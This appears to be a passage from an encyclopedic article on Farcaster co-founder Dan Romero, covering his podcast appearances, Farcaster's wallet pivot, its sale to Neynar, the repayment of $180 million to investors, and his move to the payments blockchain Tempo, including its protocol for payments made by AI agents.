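He also used the show to talk about building a company. On February 10, 2024, he quoted Andreessen's definition of product-market fit as "being in a good market with a product that can satisfy that market." Two weeks later, he and Torenberg recorded an episode about Farcaster, which was growing quickly after the launch of Frames.

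On April 7 all three hosts interviewed Li Jin, who, like Romero, had a professional stake in crypto. They discussed meme coins, which are cryptocurrencies that trade mainly on the popularity of a joke. They also discussed the attention economy, in which companies compete for people's time, and what Moment of Zen calls "spiritual parallels".

### Leaving the show

From April 2024 Romero appeared only in episodes about crypto. The guest after Jin was Mike Rainbow, who discussed how crypto could remove middlemen from finance and social platforms, according to Moment of Zen's listing. On May 20, the day before the funding announcement, Carlos Pereira of the investment firm BITKRAFT Ventures was the guest and talked about crypto in gaming and betting. Romero was then absent for nearly three months. He returned on August 17 for an interview with his former boss, Brian Armstrong, about Coinbase's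 products and its lobbying in Washington.

That is the last new episode in which Torenberg and colleagues name him as a speaker. They give no reason for his absence. He still appeared on podcasts, and in December 2024 he was the guest for more than two hours on *Why Information Should Flow on Protocols* (2024).

Moment of Zen continued until at least August 9, 2025, still under Turpentine's name and with Romero's name still in its description. Most of the new conversations that year were between Torenberg and the analyst Samo Burja, on subjects such as Roman industry and Indian politics. In other weeks, the show ran recordings from elsewhere. Torenberg, meanwhile, had become a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, where he and the firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz interviewed Altman for *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*.

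## The turn to a wallet, the sale of Farcaster and the move to Tempo, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 Merkle Manufactory built a wallet into Warpcast, so people could hold and trade cryptocurrency in the same app as their feed. The company charged a fee on trades, with a lower rate for paying subscribers. The wallet started as one feature among several, but by December it was the company's main strategy.

In *Farcaster's Dan Romero on Rebuilding Social Media the Right Way*, Guzman (2025) interviewed Romero in April about competing with X. Romero conceded that people who had expected X to collapse under Elon Musk were wrong, but thought its treatment of writers and entrepreneurs had given Farcaster an opening. They had used Twitter to send readers to their own work, but X now showed posts with outside links to fewer people, which Farcaster did not do. He also predicted that 2025 would bring crypto's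 "first breakout app that is non-speculative", though eight months later he was steering his own company toward trading.

Farcaster also distributed $25,000 a week to users, or $1.3 million a year, in the stablecoin USDC. Romero said the money mattered less than the leaderboard, and that people who had posted on social media for 15 years had never earned anything from it. He had come to believe that most people would get their first cryptocurrency as a reward like this rather than by buying it, provided the system could keep out abuse. He was more cautious about launching a Farcaster token. Whatever the mechanism, he expected a burst of interest and then a falling price unless the network created lasting value.

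In May the company renamed its app from Warpcast to Farcaster. Farcaster had been the protocol's name, but developers increasingly called the protocol Snapchain, after its new storage layer. The developer vrypan, who had joined in July 2022 as user number 280, thought the new names matched a change in priorities. In vrypan's view, the protocol was originally meant to last while apps came and went, but now it existed to support one app.

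In late October the company bought Clanker, a tool for launching tokens on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started. A user can tag Clanker in a post that names a new token, and the software creates the token. Most tokens made this way are meme coins, so the purchase tied Farcaster more closely to speculation.

### "It didn't work for us"

Romero explained the new strategy in a series of posts in December 2025. On December 1 he wrote that despite many attempts and "a few short-lived spikes", the team had found no sustainable way to make a Twitter-like network grow. DL News' *Farcaster, EigenCloud reckon with missteps in pivot to trading and AI* quotes his conclusion, "no product-market fit". On December 7 he wrote that the company had put the social network first for 4.5 years and "it didn't work for us". The wallet was growing, so new features and marketing would focus on it.

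According to The Block's *Farcaster shifts focus to wallet service over social app, citing growth potential* (2025), Romero expected people who came for the wallet to become loyal users of the protocol. The company would use its existing network to add social features to the wallet, and he did not present the change as giving up on that network. The strategy resembles one that Chris Dixon, whose firm had invested in Farcaster, described in 2015 as "come for the tool, stay for the network". It addresses the problem Romero had met with his first recruits, who saw no reason to return to a network without an audience, because a wallet is useful even if nobody else has one.

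The second step is the weak point, because someone who opens an app to trade a token has no obvious reason to start posting there, and Romero offered no figures on how many wallet users had done so. He called the wallet "the closest we've been to product-market fit in five years", a modest claim given Farcaster's record in those years. The Block also reported that Farcaster earned $1.84 million in the fourth quarter of 2025, down 85 percent from a year earlier. This implies earnings of about $12 million in the last quarter of 2024, which is several times what storage fees had raised in the network's whole history, so the figure must include other income.

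Supporters called the decision pragmatic. Critics worried about the network's culture and felt it no longer had a place for people who did not trade. Romero told those who disliked the new direction to try another client, build one or "consider another social network", according to The Defiant's *Farcaster Abandons Social Network Strategy to Focus on Wallet*. The first two suggestions follow from Farcaster's design, which was meant to let users leave the app without leaving the network, but they were less helpful to users who liked no other client and could not build their own.

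vrypan had already made a more technical objection after the Clanker purchase. By late 2024, in his view, the company had come to treat anything short of tenfold or hundredfold growth as a threat to its existence. It celebrated developers whose small apps attracted new users and mostly ignored requests from those who worked directly with the protocol. He admired the team and thought the wallet was one of the best he had used. But he said that if they had to choose between building the iPhone and Linux, the free operating system that thousands of volunteers maintain, they would choose the iPhone every time. He could imagine a future in which the app succeeded and the company shut down the protocol because it no longer needed it.

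### The sale to Neynar

On January 21, 2026, about seven weeks after the turn to a wallet strategy, Neynar announced that it was buying Farcaster. Neynar took over the protocol, the main app and Clanker, and hired part of the Clanker team. Merkle Manufactory was not part of the deal and kept its cash. According to Bankless' *Farcaster Decentralized Social Network Bought by Ecosystem Developer Neynar*, the parties did not disclose the price or any other terms.

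Neynar was an obvious buyer because many Farcaster apps already ran on its infrastructure. In *Neynar is acquiring Farcaster*, Neynar's founders, Rish and Manan (2026), promised no immediate product changes and said the wallet would keep working as before. They planned to serve "builders", people who make software, art or music, and help them get from an idea to regular income. They acknowledged that their team was small and would need to prioritize. Haun Ventures had backed both companies.

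After rumors spread that Farcaster was closing, Romero replied on X on January 22 that it was "not shutting down" and that the protocol would continue to work. According to The Block's *Farcaster to repay $180 million to venture backers* (2026), he said Farcaster had about 250,000 monthly active users in December and more than 100,000 funded wallets. He also said Merkle Manufactory planned to return all $180 million it had raised.

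Four days later, Roberts (2026) gave a much harsher account in *A crypto social media network's failure raises an awkward question*. He wrote that Farcaster had never built an audience beyond bots and a small group of venture capitalists, and that the founders had covered their exit with a face-saving "sale" (his quotation marks). He did credit Romero for returning the money. More broadly, he argued that in 17 years crypto had produced three widely used products, all financial: Bitcoin, stablecoins and decentralized finance.

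Romero's figures do not refute this. A monthly count includes anyone who opened the app once, and a funded wallet may hold only a small reward that Farcaster paid its owner. But Roberts gave no count of the bots, and in an article the previous October he had cited a report of fewer than 5,000 daily users in 2024, far below other counts from that year. The network was clearly still running but had not grown into the business that investors valued at $1 billion. Romero later came close to agreeing. PYMNTS's *Tempo’s Dan Romero on Crypto’s Barbell Economy*, published in June 2026, reports his conclusion that much of crypto's consumer vision "didn't work".

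Some users judged the founders more kindly. In *Thoughts on Farcaster*, Westenberg (2026) argued that they had spent five years on real infrastructure and admitted failure instead of promoting a token and leaving. She called this integrity by crypto standards. She stayed on the network because she liked the conversation there.

### Returning $180 million

A company that has paid staff for more than five years cannot normally return all the money it raised. When Merkle Manufactory closed its $150 million round in May 2024, it said it still had 80 percent of the $30 million it had raised earlier. That $24 million would have given it a total of $174 million.

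Roberts (2025), in *Crypto founders are getting very rich, very fast—again*, reported that investors used at least $15 million of the $150 million to buy shares from Romero in a secondary sale, where the money goes to the seller instead of the company. That left the company with at most $135 million from the round and about $159 million in all, $21 million less than it later promised to return.

How it closed the gap can only be inferred. At 4.5 percent a year, close to what short-term US government debt paid over the period, $159 million would have earned about $12 million in interest in 20 months. The other $9 million, and the money for salaries, servers, user rewards and the purchase of Clanker, must have come from elsewhere. Revenue and the proceeds of the sale to Neynar are the most likely sources, though gains on cryptocurrency or a contribution from Romero are also possible. If the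 plan left out the shares he sold, the company would have needed only $165 million, but he said "the full $180 million".

Several investors, including Balaji Srinivasan, publicly confirmed the plan, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Social Platform To Repay $180 Million to Venture Backers* (2026). None of the January reports confirms that the money arrived. Unchained's *Farcaster Winds Down as Backers Reclaim $180 Million* called the outcome unusual for crypto, where failing projects more often struggle on or quietly disappear. Even full repayment would give investors no profit, and those who invested in 2022 would have waited three and a half years to get their money back.

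The share sale complicates the credit Romero received, because he sold part of his stake at a high valuation, while investors who kept theirs could at best hope to break even. Roberts asked whether payouts like this weaken a founder's motivation, and Romero did not respond to his questions. Derek Colla, a lawyer who has helped structure many such deals, did not think money was the problem here. He said Romero "grinds harder than anyone", but also that great founders prefer to keep their shares.

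### Whether anyone could sell a decentralized network

Many people thought the sale contradicted Farcaster's purpose. They argued that the two founders could not have sold the network unless they had controlled it all along. The usual reply is that Neynar bought an app and some code and took over maintaining the protocol, while users kept their keys, followers and posts and could take them to another client.

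The reply is right that Alice keeps her account and followers whoever owns the app. But she also needs somewhere to publish, and after the sale Neynar ran the main app, maintained the protocol and supplied the tools behind many of the alternatives, so she could change clients and still depend on it. If vrypan was right that Merkle Manufactory and perhaps Neynar ran the only validators, the sale may have put all of them under one owner. Westenberg says Neynar also acquired the protocol's contracts, the blockchain programs that manage accounts. How much this matters depends on what the contracts allow their administrator to change.

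Network School bought Farcaster in October 2026. Balaji Srinivasan had founded the school as a residential community for people interested in technology and in the ideas of his book *The Network State*. In January, he had said the handover to Neynar could bring the network closer to real decentralization. The school's purchase led to bans and read-only accounts, whose holders can see posts but cannot publish.

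A ban breaks the standard in Varun Srinivasan's 2022 essay if the validators enforce it, but not if only the main app does. A user banned from the app can open another client, sign a message with the same key and reach the same followers, which is the case the founders designed for. If the validators refuse her messages, she can't publish through any client that relies on them, though she can still prove who she is and read what others write.

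The one option left to people who run their own servers is to restart the network with different validators. Posts are public and signed, so a group of users could in principle do this from a copy like the one vrypan kept at home, but they would then have to persuade everyone else to follow. The artist eirrann described the sale as "a sufficiently decentralized compromise meeting its buyer" in an October 2026 note, *farcaster as I knew it is dead*.

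Users owned their identities, and when the network ran on hubs, anyone could run a server that passed on posts, so the charge that Farcaster was never decentralized is overstated. The move to a few validators made the network more reliable but gave a future owner much more power over who could post.

### Tempo

On February 9, 2026, less than three weeks after the sale, Romero and Varun Srinivasan announced that they had joined Tempo, a blockchain for stablecoin payments started in 2025 by the payments company Stripe and the investment firm Paradigm. Paradigm had previously been Romero's lead investor. "Stablecoins are a generational opportunity," he wrote, according to DL News' *Farcaster co-founders join Stripe’s Tempo blockchain following Neynar acquisition*.

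Romero leads go-to-market at Tempo, as he said at Stripe's 2026 conference. In his announcement, he looked forward to working with Matt Huang, Paradigm's co-founder, and the engineer Georgios Konstantopoulos. TBPN Digest's *Dan Romero leaves Farcaster for Tempo, the Stripe/Paradigm stablecoin L1* (2026), a summary of an interview he gave that day, mistakenly says he left to lead Tempo.

Romero bases his argument for a separate payments blockchain on what he calls a "barbell", with Bitcoin and speculative trading at one end and stablecoins at the other. On a general-purpose blockchain the two compete for the same capacity, so a rush of trading can raise fees and delay everyone's payments. He told PYMNTS that payments companies do not want to share a server with the New York Stock Exchange. He also credited the GENIUS Act, the US law on stablecoins, with giving the industry "a regulatory tailwind,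 not a headwind". The host, Karen Webster, asked how many payment blockchains the world needs. The question matters for a newcomer because a payment network, like a social network, is of little use until other people join.

Part of his case concerns AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. In the February interview he described an agent that finds a service accepting stablecoins, signs up and pays without human help. Tempo aimed to support such payments from the start. Fortune (2025) reported that Paradigm planned for payments by agents, remittances and very small transactions, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were among the companies involved in the design.

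Tempo opened to the public on March 18, 2026, earlier than the second-quarter date given in February, and released the Machine Payments Protocol with Stripe the same day. Weiss (2026), in *Stripe-backed crypto startup Tempo releases AI payments protocol, launches blockchain*, reported that Tempo had raised $500 million at a $5 billion valuation and that the protocol handles both fiat and cryptocurrency.

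The Defiant's *Tempo Goes Live on Mainnet, Unveils Machine Payments Protocol with Stripe* describes the protocol's main feature, called sessions. An agent authorizes a spending limit upfront, then makes many small payments without a separate blockchain transaction for each. For example, an agent researching a company with a $5 limit could make up to 250 lookups in a database that charges 2 cents per lookup. Paying by card would be impractical because processors commonly add a fixed fee of around 30 cents to every payment.

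Romero discussed the idea at Stripe's conference with Shan Aggarwal, Coinbase's chief business officer, whom he had hired there. In the transcript, Stripe's *When AI starts spending*, Romero is more skeptical than his job might suggest. He pointed out that very small payments had always failed before, and asked whether adding the safeguards that stablecoins lack would bring back the costs of the card system. Aggarwal expected cards to remain better for expensive purchases because buyers can dispute a charge, while most stablecoin payments are irreversible. Romero, however, had seen at Coinbase how reversed card payments made fraud costly.

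He did not expect one standard to win. Coinbase had its own, x402, and he thought agents would use whichever a seller accepted, much as they can write in several programming languages. If a seller took no stablecoins, an agent could pay with a virtual card. The prediction is sensible, but it weakens the case for stablecoins in particular. An agent that switches payment methods to save a tenth of a percent will also leave Tempo as soon as a cheaper option appears.

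Romero agreed that payments by agents had not taken off, and complained of "chart crime" on crypto Twitter, where people post impressive volumes without explaining what is behind them. He felt that the payment infrastructure was solved, but two problems remained. Sellers do not want anonymous agents, so a person often still has to sign up with an email address. Someone also has to turn ordinary money into stablecoins before an agent can spend them, and that step attracts fraud. Coinbase had faced the same problems of verifying identity and converting dollars when he joined it in 2014.

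In April 2026 Tempo set up a unit to advise businesses and financial institutions on adopting stablecoins (Kubinec, 2026, *Stripe and Paradigm-backed blockchain Tempo launches advisory unit to promote stablecoin adoption*). In September the payments company Ripple adopted the Machine Payments Protocol to let agents spend its currencies, XRP and the stablecoin RLUSD (Smith, 2026, *Ripple Bets on Stripe and Tempo's Payment Standard*). That helps to spread the standard, but a payment in XRP does not need Tempo's blockchain, so adoption of the protocol is a poor measure of business on the network. Demand from agents was still uncertain. At a San Francisco conference at the end of September, Renbarger (2026, *Early Optimism Reigns on Agentic Commerce + Personal Agents*) found great enthusiasm, but also a recognition that it was "still early days" for people to hand financial decisions to AI.
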